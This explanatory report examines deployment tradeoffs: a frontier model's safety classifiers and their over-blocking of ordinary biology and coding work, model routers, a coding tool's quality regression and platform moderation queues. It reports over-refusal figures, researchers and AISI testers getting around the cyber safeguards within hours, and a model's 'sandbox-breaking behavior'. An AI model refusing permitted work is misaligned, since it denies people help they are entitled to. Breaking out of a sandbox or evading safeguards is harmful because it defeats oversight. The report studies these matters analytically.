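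Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government responded with export controls that required Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

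Anthropic then found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. It still worked with the government to train a new classifier against the reported technique. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

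In August, Anthropic loosened the biology filter. It had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms to more people, but requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

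Anthropic loosened the filters again with Fable 5.2 in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. The table gives Anthropic's current rules for all Fable models.

| Request | What happens in Anthropic's apps | Charge for a block before any output |
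|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | No |
| Much dual-use biology, such as virology and drug design | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
| Some frontier language model development | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | No model answers | Yes |

Anthropic has since added similar filters to its Opus models, with narrower safety margins for less capable ones. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 has no biology fallback because it is less able than Fable 5 to carry out long, novel research. The more capable Opus 5.5 has a biology fallback. Security and life-science organizations can apply to verification programs for less restricted access, but the security program does not yet cover Opus 5.5.

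### How often fallback happens, and to whom

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This isn't directly comparable with two much smaller figures: the 0.05% of traffic that an earlier filter flagged, given in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and the 0.03% estimate for the hidden safeguard alone. The units also differ, because a session can contain many exchanges. If a filter had a 0.05% chance of flagging each exchange, independently of the others, it would flag at least one in about 4.9% of sessions with 100 exchanges.

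The average also hides large differences between subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a small outside test with 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The filter blocked 43 of them, or 36%. It blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 on virology. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test shows the filter at only one point in time, before the August change. Fifteen questions per subject is too few for precise rates, but the difference between biology and mathematics is too large to be due to chance.

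Professional testers found the same pattern. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to another model on about 8% of the tasks in one general index, mostly science questions, and refused about 35% of the tasks in a test of long agent work. The testing company Vals AI calculated the model's scores twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once counting every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%. A manager who looked only at the overall index would see no problem with the filter, but a biologist could find the model nearly useless.

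Some blocked requests had little to do with biology as a science. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a user who asked how misinformation about cancer spreads online and got Opus 4.8 instead. The same happened to the developer Osmani with a statistics calculator for clinical trial data. Programmers also complained after the June classifier was introduced. *False Positives* reports that developers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed particularly affected, and that terms in a file such as "unsafe", an ordinary Rust keyword, could trigger the filter.

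Users can also pay for the filter's mistakes. At launch, Bricken and colleagues wrote that customers would not pay for the input when a block came before any output. Anthropic now charges for such blocks in three of the four categories in the table, and says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It chose the three categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. A biologist whose harmless request triggers a fallback pays for both the blocked request and the Opus answer, though Anthropic credits part of the cost of switching models.

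API customers also have to build and maintain the fallback themselves. Between June and August, a pharmacy that used Fable 5 would probably have had many ordinary drug questions blocked. If its developers had forgotten to configure fallback in one part of the assistant, customers whose questions were blocked there would have received no answer. With fallback configured everywhere, Opus 4.8 would have answered many of the pharmacy's hardest questions, and a router team that recorded only which model it had requested would not have noticed the switch.

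### The case for and against a wide margin

Anthropic's main argument for the wide margin is that a single missed request could be catastrophic. Suppose one in every 10,000 biology requests in the margin came from someone developing a weapon. Blocking all of them would be worthwhile if missing the dangerous request were at least 9,999 times as bad as an unnecessary fallback, which is easy to believe of a biological weapon. Anthropic also judged that Fable 5 could give such a person abilities unavailable elsewhere. It estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology.

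Some evidence suggests that the filters stop what they are meant to. Anthropic ran Fable 5's cybersecurity filter on a test of how far a model can get in exploiting software flaws, and the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Attackers who target the filter do better. Within hours, testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a way to get answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get through several steps of an attack but could not reliably complete a long one.

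The argument for a safety margin is weaker when the blocked help is available elsewhere. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do, so the June classifier probably denied attackers very little. It still inconvenienced programmers. Its clearest benefit may have been that it helped resolve the dispute with the government, which restored everyone's access to Fable 5.

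Sending a high-school biology question to Opus 4.8 protects nobody if Opus 4.8 answers it fully, though it barely affects the student. The safety margin matters most in advanced research, where Fable 5 can do things that Opus 4.8 cannot. Misuse would be most dangerous there, and a wrong block would hinder legitimate scientists the most.

The August change removed about 85% of biology fallbacks, and Anthropic found that the new filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. This suggests that much of the original biology margin was unnecessary once the company had a better classifier, and it supports Anthropic's description of the wide margin as a temporary drawback of releasing the model early. Goldman reports that even Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, called the launch settings "a little too trigger-happy". But the restriction has lasted much longer for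 professional biologists, since Anthropic still does not recommend Fable models for their research.

Other critics objected to Anthropic having the power to decide. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that the company was using its best model for frontier AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. Making the hidden safeguard visible did not answer either objection. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop that category of refusals.

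Outsiders cannot calculate the exchange rate that Anthropic chose. In its announcements about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic reports how often they trigger and how much biology fallbacks decreased, but does not estimate how many harmful requests the wider margin stopped that a narrower one would have missed.

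## Routers, reasoning effort and caches: components that save money and time

A router's exchange rate is often a number that an engineer on the team can look up and change, whereas outsiders cannot calculate the exchange rate behind Anthropic's safety filters. Companies save money and time, at the risk of worse answers, by routing requests to cheaper models, limiting reasoning effort (how much a model works through before it answers), and using caches, which store finished work so that the system does not have to repeat it.

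### The routing rule

A typical router estimates how likely each model is to answer a question correctly, and how much money and time the answer will take. It then picks the model with the highest score:

score = estimated quality − λ · estimated cost − κ · estimated delay

The weights λ and κ set how much quality the company will give up to save a dollar or a second. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, give the rule without the delay term. They note that if the estimates are accurate, no other rule achieves higher average accuracy for the same average cost.

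Suppose the pharmacy's small model answers 80% of questions correctly at $0.002 each, and its large model answers 88% correctly at $0.03 each. Leaving delay aside, the large model costs $0.028 more per question and adds 8 percentage points of accuracy. If a correct answer is worth V dollars more than a wrong one, the large model is worth using when:

0.08 · V > $0.028, or V > $0.35

Over a week of 100,000 questions, the large model would cost $2,800 more and give 8,000 more correct answers, which again comes to $0.35 each.

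In the routing rule, λ is 1 divided by V, the value of a correct answer. At a λ of 2 per dollar, a correct answer is worth $0.50, and the rule picks the large model, which scores 0.82 against the small model's 0.796. At a λ of 5, a correct answer is worth $0.20, and the rule picks the small model, which scores 0.79 against 0.73. Whoever sets λ is deciding whether the pharmacy gives 8,000 more wrong answers a week. If the large model also takes four seconds longer and the pharmacy values each second of a customer's time at one cent, the large model is the better choice only when a correct answer is worth more than $0.85.

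A useful router makes these estimates separately for each question. The figures in the table are invented, and the costs are the same as before.

| Question | Small model correct | Large model correct | Price of each additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 99% | 99.5% | $5.60 |
| Usual dose of a common painkiller | 90% | 95% | $0.56 |
| Interaction between three drugs | 50% | 80% | $0.09 |

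If the pharmacy values every correct answer at $0.50, only the interaction question goes to the large model. But a single λ gives the same weight to a wrong answer about opening hours, which wastes a trip, and a wrong answer about a dose, which could put someone in hospital. The router team could use a different value for each type of question, but only the pharmacists can say what those values should be.

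Some routers use a threshold instead of a weighted score. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes one for AI agents that issue commands to other software, such as looking up a share price or placing an order. The router estimates each model's chance of getting the command right and picks the cheapest model above a threshold. With a threshold of 75%, such a router would use the pharmacy's small model for any question it had an 80% chance of answering correctly, even if the large model were almost certain to be right. When every model seems likely to fail, the router returns the request to the agent, which can ask the user for clarification or try the most expensive model anyway.

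Agarwal and colleagues set a budget per request and used software to search for the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy within it. The budget serves the same purpose as λ, and someone still has to set it.

### What routers save in practice

Agarwal and colleagues tested a router that chose among eight models on 9,746 requests. It got 78.3% of commands right, compared with 75.6% for the best single model, GPT-5.3-chat, and cost 59% less. Switching from that model to the router was therefore a Pareto improvement in accuracy and cost. This was possible because the larger models were not consistently better at this work, and some models with low list prices wrote such long answers that they cost more overall.

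After that improvement, the budget became a tradeoff between accuracy and savings. A larger budget raised accuracy to 79.7% but reduced the saving to 34%, so each additional correct command cost roughly 12 cents. Whether that is a good price depends on the command. In one of the paper's examples, an agent sells shares when the user asked it to buy them.

Agarwal and colleagues also interviewed a dozen teams at large companies and found that they tend to use large, popular models for everything and overspend as a result. These teams had set the balance between cost and accuracy by habit.

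Papers on earlier routers also report large savings. *LLMRank* (2025) describes performance-first, balanced and cost-first versions of one router, which differ only in λ. The balanced version scored 1.8% lower than a 2023 version of GPT-4 at nearly a twelfth of the cost. *LLMRouter* (2026) compares routers at five pairs of weights, from one that ignores cost to one that weights cost four times as heavily as performance. A company that uses either still has to choose how to weight cost against performance.

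Independent comparisons are less favorable to routers. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers that chose among 13 leading models. At best, the routers were 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the strongest single model, or matched its accuracy for 31.7% less money. Several did worse than GPT-5 alone. OpenRouter, a commercial service that chooses from a much larger set of models, scored 24.7% lower.

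Wang and colleagues at Fastino Labs compared routers with a stricter baseline, choosing a model at random. If the pharmacy flipped a coin to choose the model for each question, it would get 84% of answers right at an average cost of $0.016, so a router that costs the same and gets 83% right is worse than the coin. They tested six commercial routers in 14 configurations on 800 questions, including coding, mathematics and office work. None beat a random mix of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5 at the same average cost. The worst was 10.5 points behind, and Microsoft's router was 2 to 8 points behind, depending on its setting.

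The main reason was the choice of models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so even a perfect router between the two could gain little, and a router that used other models could lose a lot. Wang and colleagues' own router for this pair also did no better than chance. Their questions came from standard tests, which may not resemble what customers ask. Still, a company considering a router should first try choosing at random between two good models.

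The two comparisons differ on whether models have specialties. Li and colleagues found that different small models led in mathematics, coding and logic, which would make routing between them useful. Wang and colleagues found little specialization among 26 newer models, most of which seemed simply better or worse overall. Both found that adding more models soon stops helping.

Routers also tend not to account for waiting time. Li and colleagues knew of no routing method that optimized accuracy, cost and delay together. Two of their models had similar accuracy and cost, but one took about 262 seconds and the other about 32. A router with no delay term would have no basis for choosing between them, so some customers would wait nearly four minutes longer for no benefit.

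### Which questions get the better model

One might expect a router to save the expensive model for the hardest questions. The routing rule often does something else, and Wang and colleagues explain why with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. It gives the chance that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d:

chance of a correct answer = σ(θ − d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

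The benefit of using a strong model instead of a weak one is σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d). The table shows this benefit for a strong model with ability θ₁ = 2 and a weak one with ability θ₂ = 0.

| Difficulty | Strong model | Weak model | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (easy) | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| 1 (medium) | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 5 (very hard) | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

The strong model helps most with questions of medium difficulty. Both models usually fail on very hard questions, so a router that maximizes average accuracy for its budget will send those to the cheap model along with the easy ones. Wang and colleagues confirmed this when they found that sending the second-hardest fifth of their questions to an expensive model gave 6.3 points more accuracy than sending the hardest fifth.

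At the pharmacy, a question about a patient with kidney failure who takes nine medicines might therefore go to the small model. Wang and colleagues believe users would want the stronger model to try such questions, and would choose it if they knew what the router had done. They acknowledge that this is a judgment and propose grading routers partly on how often hard questions reach the stronger model. The pharmacy might prefer to send these questions to a pharmacist, but the router team gets no credit for that if its score counts only correct answers and model costs.

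The rule also favors questions with short answers, because longer answers cost more. In Wang and colleagues' tests, giving the expensive model the 20% of questions with the shortest expected answers cost 1.5% as much as giving it the hardest 20%, and accuracy was only 1.6 points lower. But questions with long answers tended to be harder, so the people with the most complicated problems would get the weaker model. Five of the 14 commercial configurations showed this pattern.

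### How caches affect routing

Each time a customer sends another message, the model has to process the whole conversation so far. A prompt cache stores the results of that processing, which makes the next message cheaper and faster to process. If a router changes models in the middle of a conversation, the new model cannot use the old one's cache.

Suppose, using invented prices, that processing a long conversation costs $0.01 without a cache and $0.001 with one, and that a different model would save $0.005 on each answer. Switching for one message saves $0.005 but adds $0.009 in processing costs. If the new model also answers the next message, the savings reach $0.01 and exceed the added cost. A router that counts only the next message's costs would reject this switch, while one that ignores the cache would switch even for a single message.

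In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, choosing the model separately for each message worked best, even with caches. Favoring the model already in use cost 7.3% more at similar accuracy, and choosing only at the first message lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. The result could easily differ for a product with longer conversations or different cache prices, so a team that changes how long its cache lasts may need to tell the team that runs the router.

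### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI brought routing to a mass audience in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router to choose between them. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) lists the router's inputs as the type of conversation, its expected complexity, the tools needed and any request from the user for more thought.

Many users disliked the routing. Some found it opaque and unreliable, and some suspected OpenAI of using it to send expensive requests to cheaper models, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Anand Chowdhary, who co-founded an AI sales company, told Fortune (2025) that when the routing "whiffs, it feels broken." Fortune also reports that OpenAI fixed faults in the routing and restored an older model, GPT-4o, for paying users. Within days, users could choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes.

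The overall figures do not support the suspicion about cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays a WIRED report that use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The router may have given some people a weaker model than they wanted, but far more people were getting the expensive reasoning models than before.

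On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. After that, they got the fast model unless they selected reasoning from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give the reason as "to maximize choice". A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, as The Decoder also reports. Slower answers could plausibly have that effect, but a single source is weak evidence of its size.

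Free users had rarely used reasoning before the router arrived, so most of them probably went back to fast answers. That would have saved OpenAI money, shortened waiting times and helped its daily user numbers. The only reason to keep the router was the quality of answers to hard questions, and OpenAI's note gives no figure for how quality would change. The new arrangement formally gave users more choice, but most of them probably kept the default.

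Subscribers to Plus and the more expensive plans kept automatic switching for another nine months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes how the switching worked in June 2026, when subscribers could turn it off. OpenAI then retired it for Plus and Pro on September 14.

| Date | Reasoning for free and Go users | Reasoning for Plus and Pro users |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Automatic | Automatic, with manual choice added within days |
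| December 11, 2025 | Manual | Automatic or manual |
| September 14, 2026 | Manual | Manual |

Most people now have to choose for themselves how much a model thinks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Plus subscribers choose a thinking level from "Instant" to "High", and more expensive plans offer levels up to "Pro". Free and Go users have a "Think" button. OpenAI explained in October that typing "think harder" does not change the level on Plus and Pro. Business customers can still turn on automatic extra thinking, and their administrators may control which models employees can use.

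OpenAI recommends low settings for everyday questions and higher ones for planning, research or coding. The Decoder doubts that people will follow this advice, since they largely ignored the earlier menu of models. It also points out that the Think button makes a small model reason for longer rather than switching to a stronger one. A free user can therefore wait longer for a more accurate answer, but has to pay to use a better model.

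ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety on the plans where users otherwise choose for themselves. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that moves sensitive or emotional conversations to a reasoning model, one message at a time, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). OpenAI has therefore let users decide the tradeoff between speed and accuracy but kept control of the one that involves safety.

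OpenAI also continues to adjust what each setting means. On January 10, 2026, it shortened the thinking time for "Standard" and "Light" because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. The update also accidentally shortened the thinking time for "Extended", and OpenAI did not restore it until February 4. For more than three weeks, users who chose "Extended" to get more careful answers got less thinking than they had asked for.

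### The decline of Claude Code

Anthropic had a similar but more serious problem that spring. Users of Claude Code, the company's tool for writing software with its models, complained for weeks that it had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| In effect, 2026 | Change | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Shorter waits and lower usage | Users found the tool less intelligent |
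| March 26 to April 10 | Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after an hour | A faster, cheaper restart | A bug kept deleting reasoning after every later message |
| April 16 to April 20 | Instruction to keep messages short | Less text from a wordy model | Scores fell 3% on one evaluation |

Anthropic chose the first change deliberately. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, and it let users do more before reaching their usage limits. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product.

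Anthropic added several reminders that users could raise the setting again, but most stayed on medium. After more complaints, the company reversed the decision, which it called "the wrong tradeoff". Users had said they would rather start with the more intelligent setting and lower it for simple tasks. The tests had correctly measured the gains and losses from medium effort, but they could not measure how much users cared about each.

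Anthropic meant the caching change to be nearly harmless. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to the reasons for its previous edits. After an hour of inactivity, the cache would have expired and the system would have to reprocess the whole conversation anyway, so Anthropic planned to delete the old reasoning once at that point to reduce the amount of processing.

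The bug made the system delete all but the most recent block of reasoning with every later message. If a user sent a message while the model was working on a task, even the reasoning for that task disappeared. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had started, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. The deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

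Lower reasoning effort made the tool faster but somewhat less intelligent, and a reasonable person could have preferred either setting. The bug made the tool worse and used up more of people's allowances with no benefit, so Anthropic only had to find and fix it. Calling both of them tradeoffs would make the bug sound like a defensible decision.

The word limit falls somewhere between the two. Before releasing Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, Anthropic told the model to use no more than 25 words between actions and 100 in most final replies. Anthropic wanted shorter output but didn't know it was also giving up some coding ability, because several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Kazman and colleagues describe designers making tradeoffs "unconsciously", which fits this case well.

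### Why the tests missed it

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems. Each change went unnoticed for a different reason.

The caching bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and employees' everyday use. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal version. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most sessions even when employees tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

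The word limit passed because the original tests were too narrow. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the instructions one at a time. Tests of the lower default effort did show a small loss of intelligence, which Anthropic decided to accept.

From outside, the three causes looked like one vague decline. Someone who used Claude Code in short sessions in late March would have noticed only the lower effort. Someone else who had raised the effort manually but often returned to a session after lunch would have noticed only the forgetting, and a third person might have had both problems. None of the three changes was active from April 10 until April 16, when the word limit caused a new problem. Users' reports contradicted one another, and Anthropic initially struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback.

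The complaints nevertheless led Anthropic to the causes. It credits the people who used the tool's feedback command or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. On April 23, it reset all subscribers' usage limits.

Anthropic also promised that more employees would use the exact version that customers have. It will give its automated code reviewer more of the surrounding code, because Opus 4.7, though not Opus 4.6, found the bug when Anthropic reran the review of the faulty change with that context. Any change that might reduce intelligence will go through a waiting period, broader tests and a gradual release.

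That last safeguard applies only when somebody recognizes in advance that a change might reduce intelligence, which nobody did with the word limit. Anthropic's promise to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions would have covered the word limit. Better tests would not have settled the default effort level, because Anthropic already knew that medium was faster and slightly less capable, and needed to find out whether its users preferred the speed or the capability.

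## Content moderation stacks on large platforms

Social media platforms were combining classifiers with human reviewers years before chatbots had safety filters. A platform has separate classifiers for hateful posts, nudity, bullying and so on, but several of them may send posts to the same reviewers. A team that changes one classifier can therefore weaken enforcement of another team's rule.

### One post's path through the stack

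Suppose someone posts a photo of a street fight on a platform like Facebook, with a caption that insults immigrants. One classifier scores the post for violence, another for hateful content and a third for bullying. Each policy has two thresholds. The platform automatically removes posts that score above the higher threshold, sends those that score between the two to a human reviewer, and leaves the rest alone unless somebody reports them. If the thresholds for hateful content are 0.95 and 0.6, and this post scores 0.75, a reviewer will have to decide whether to remove it.

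Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a similar arrangement at Facebook, where software may remove a post when it rates a violation as nearly certain, and ranks less certain cases for review. Software also selects reviewers who know the right language and subject. According to Meta (2024), a post's place in the queue depends on how much harm it could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

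The reviewer can leave the post up, pass it to a colleague or remove it. Meta trains its classifiers on these decisions, so each decision also affects how the classifiers score later posts. If the reviewer removes the post, its author can usually appeal, and Meta restores the post if it finds the removal was wrong. A few disputes reach the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions.

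A harmful post can stay up because the classifier scored it too low, because it is still waiting in the review queue, or because the reviewer misjudged it. The team that builds the classifier controls only the first.

### Reviewers as a shared resource

Suppose the platform's reviewers work 1,000 hours a day, all of them on posts flagged for bullying or hate speech. The bullying team lowers its review threshold, which sends reviewers 6,000 more posts a day. At one minute each, these take 100 hours, so reviewers look at 3,000 fewer posts flagged for hate speech, which take two minutes each. If 5% of the added bullying posts and 20% of the unreviewed hate speech posts break the rules, the platform removes 300 more bullying posts and 600 fewer hateful ones. The bullying team's results improve, and the hate speech team's get worse even though that team changed nothing.

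Lowering the threshold for automatic removal frees reviewers' time, because software removes posts that a person would otherwise have judged. It also leads to more wrongful removals, some of which return as appeals.

Facebook built a simulator to predict the effects of changes to content review. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) explains that ordinary experiments work badly because reviewers serve several queues, so a trial in one affects the others, and because hiring and training are hard to undo. The simulator replays historical records of posts, their views, and reviewers' skills and schedules so managers can see what would have happened under a different arrangement.

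In one example, reviewers in Texas handle queue A, while reviewers in India and the Philippines handle queues B and C. A manager considers moving queue B to Texas.

| Arrangement | Reviewer hours available | Hours of work | Share of time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,660 | 1,601 | 96.4% | 189 seconds |
| Queue B moved to Texas | 1,660 | 1,653 | 99.6% | 1,343 seconds |

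Reviewer hours stay the same but posts wait seven times as long, and a manager judged only on how busy reviewers are would still call the move a success.

The simplest textbook model of a queue shows why the wait grows so fast:

average time to a decision = average review time / (1 − share of time in use)

Spare time falls from 59 hours to seven, so this formula predicts a wait about eight times as long, which is close to the simulated result. Makhijani and colleagues do not rely on such formulas because Facebook's queues do not meet the formulas' assumptions. For example, the number of incoming posts changes over time, and Facebook does not always have enough reviewers for them.

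Makhijani and colleagues also describe a measure that could be used to prioritize posts across competing queues. A post's "review value" is the amount of harm that reviewing it would prevent, relative to the effort. It can depend on the post's predicted views, severity and review time. In the table, it equals an invented severity weight times the predicted views and the chance of a violation, divided by the review time in minutes.

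| Post | Chance of violation | Predicted views | Severity | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat against a neighbor | 50% | 300 | 100 | 3 | 5,000 |
| Insult to immigrants | 60% | 10,000 | 5 | 2 | 15,000 |
| Nude photo | 80% | 40,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 64,000 |

The nude photo is reviewed first and the threat last, although the threat has by far the highest severity weight. The threat would be reviewed first only if its weight were above 1,280. A common measure like this would coordinate the moderation teams as prices coordinated the pharmacy's teams, and would stop the bullying team from displacing more valuable reviews. But whoever chooses the severity weights decides how many views of a nude photo are as bad as one view of a threat.

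Time limits can override the ranking. If the platform has promised to review every bullying report within a day, reviewers may have to handle trivial ones before serious posts of another kind.

### Tuning several thresholds together

Some platforms buy their classifiers from outside companies, which supply scores for specific features, such as weapons or rude gestures. The platform combines the scores into its own rule. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Lew and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a platform for children that removes an image if it contains a child and either a weapon or physical violence. The rule needs a threshold for each of the three features, and a score of 0.42 might be high for one but ordinary for another.

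Son and colleagues set all the thresholds together to catch as large a share of harmful posts as possible (recall) while keeping the share of removals that are correct (precision) above a target. Their method replaces each score with its rank among all the scores for that feature, which puts the features on a common scale. It then adjusts all the thresholds in small steps, with a penalty whenever precision falls below the target. This takes a few seconds and does not require retraining any classifier. On both artificial and real moderation data, the method performed better than earlier methods and rules written by moderation experts.

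In an invented example of how such a gain can arise, a platform requires 90% precision from its weapons and violence classifiers separately. Each removes 1,000 posts, of which 900 are harmful, and no post appears in both groups. The next 500 posts on the weapons list are 85% harmful, but the weapons team cannot remove them without falling below 90%. Meanwhile, the last 200 posts that the violence team removes are only 60% harmful.

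| Setting | Harmful posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each classifier meets 90% separately | 1,800 | 200 | 90.0% |
| Remove 500 more weapons posts and 200 fewer violence posts | 2,105 | 195 | 91.5% |

The platform catches 305 more harmful posts and makes five fewer mistakes. As with the pharmacy's website and app filters, neither team could have found this improvement by looking only at its own results.

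Son and colleagues suggest setting the target precision at least as high as human moderators' precision. This is a sensible minimum, but it leaves open how much higher the target should be. Recall also counts every harmful post equally, so the method would miss one video of an assault to catch two rude gestures. A platform that wants to account for severity would need to weight posts by it.

### What more reviewers could achieve

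*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) examines how well Twitter enforced its rules and what better enforcement would have cost. The researchers started with all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company. Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 of them in eight languages, with three people judging each tweet. Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online.

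About 80% of the hateful tweets in one study were still online when researchers checked. After accounting for other differences between tweets, the researchers found no evidence that Twitter was more likely to remove a hateful tweet than a neutral one. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, though violent tweets were rare enough that the study could have missed a modest difference.

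Tonneau and colleagues then tested whether software could do better. No classifier had a threshold that caught most hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. Only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and merely offensive tweets often resembled them. But the classifiers ranked tweets well, placing about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2%. From these figures, roughly one in 22 tweets in that group was hateful, so automatically removing the whole group would take down about 21 other tweets for each hateful one. If people reviewed the group instead, they would read about 22 tweets to find each one to remove, but the platform would avoid most of the wrongful removals.

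To estimate how much the platform could review, the researchers simulated moderators working through a single queue of tweets for each language. They ranked the tweets by a combination of hate score and the likes, replies and shares received in the first ten minutes. With the number of moderators the company had reported, this prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across six languages. Moderation worked reasonably well in English, French and German, but there was almost no effective moderation in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. A large reduction required roughly 1,000 moderators for German, and a similar one required at least ten times as many for Arabic.

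The table gives the estimated yearly cost of preventing 80% of exposure, with moderators paid $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices.

| Content | Estimated cost | Maximum fine used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% of global revenue | 10% of global revenue (United Kingdom) |
| German | $21 million | €50 million (Germany) |
| All eight languages | 7.9% of global revenue | 10% of global revenue (United Kingdom) |

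Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. Their results support this for English and German. The case is weaker across all eight languages, where the difference between 7.9% and 10% was not statistically significant and no single regulator covers all the content.

The comparison with maximum fines also assumes more enforcement than has happened. If a company thought it had a one-in-ten chance of a fine worth 10% of its revenue, it would expect to lose 1%, less than the 1.3% that better English moderation would cost. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that fines work only if regulators impose them. German law already required platforms to remove illegal hate speech in 2022, but Twitter removed no more of it in German than in other languages.

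The simulation covers only text from a single day and assumes moderators act soon after a tweet appears. Its staffing figures come from a report the company published in November 2023, a year after Musk took over, so they may not match the workforce that handled the tweets. But the researchers deliberately assumed a slower review process than platforms probably use, so the real cost could be lower. The best classifiers are also probably more accurate now.

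### Meta's change in January 2025

Twitter's balance seems to have followed from its staffing, whereas Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed his company's balance publicly. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025), he said that Meta's filters were taking down too many innocent people's posts. From then on, the filters would look only for illegal content and severe violations, and would need much higher confidence before removing a post. Meta would act on milder violations only after a user reported them. Zuckerberg called this "a tradeoff" and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

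Besides changing its thresholds, Meta dropped some of its rules about immigration and gender and began replacing fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users. A classifier team could have raised its own threshold, but only a top executive could change the thresholds, the rules and the role of user reports together.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of posts and other items every day in December 2024. It estimated that one to two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, excluding its work against large spam attacks. To reduce these mistakes, Meta turned off some automated systems while it improved them, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required more than one review before a removal. By the end of March 2025, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States.

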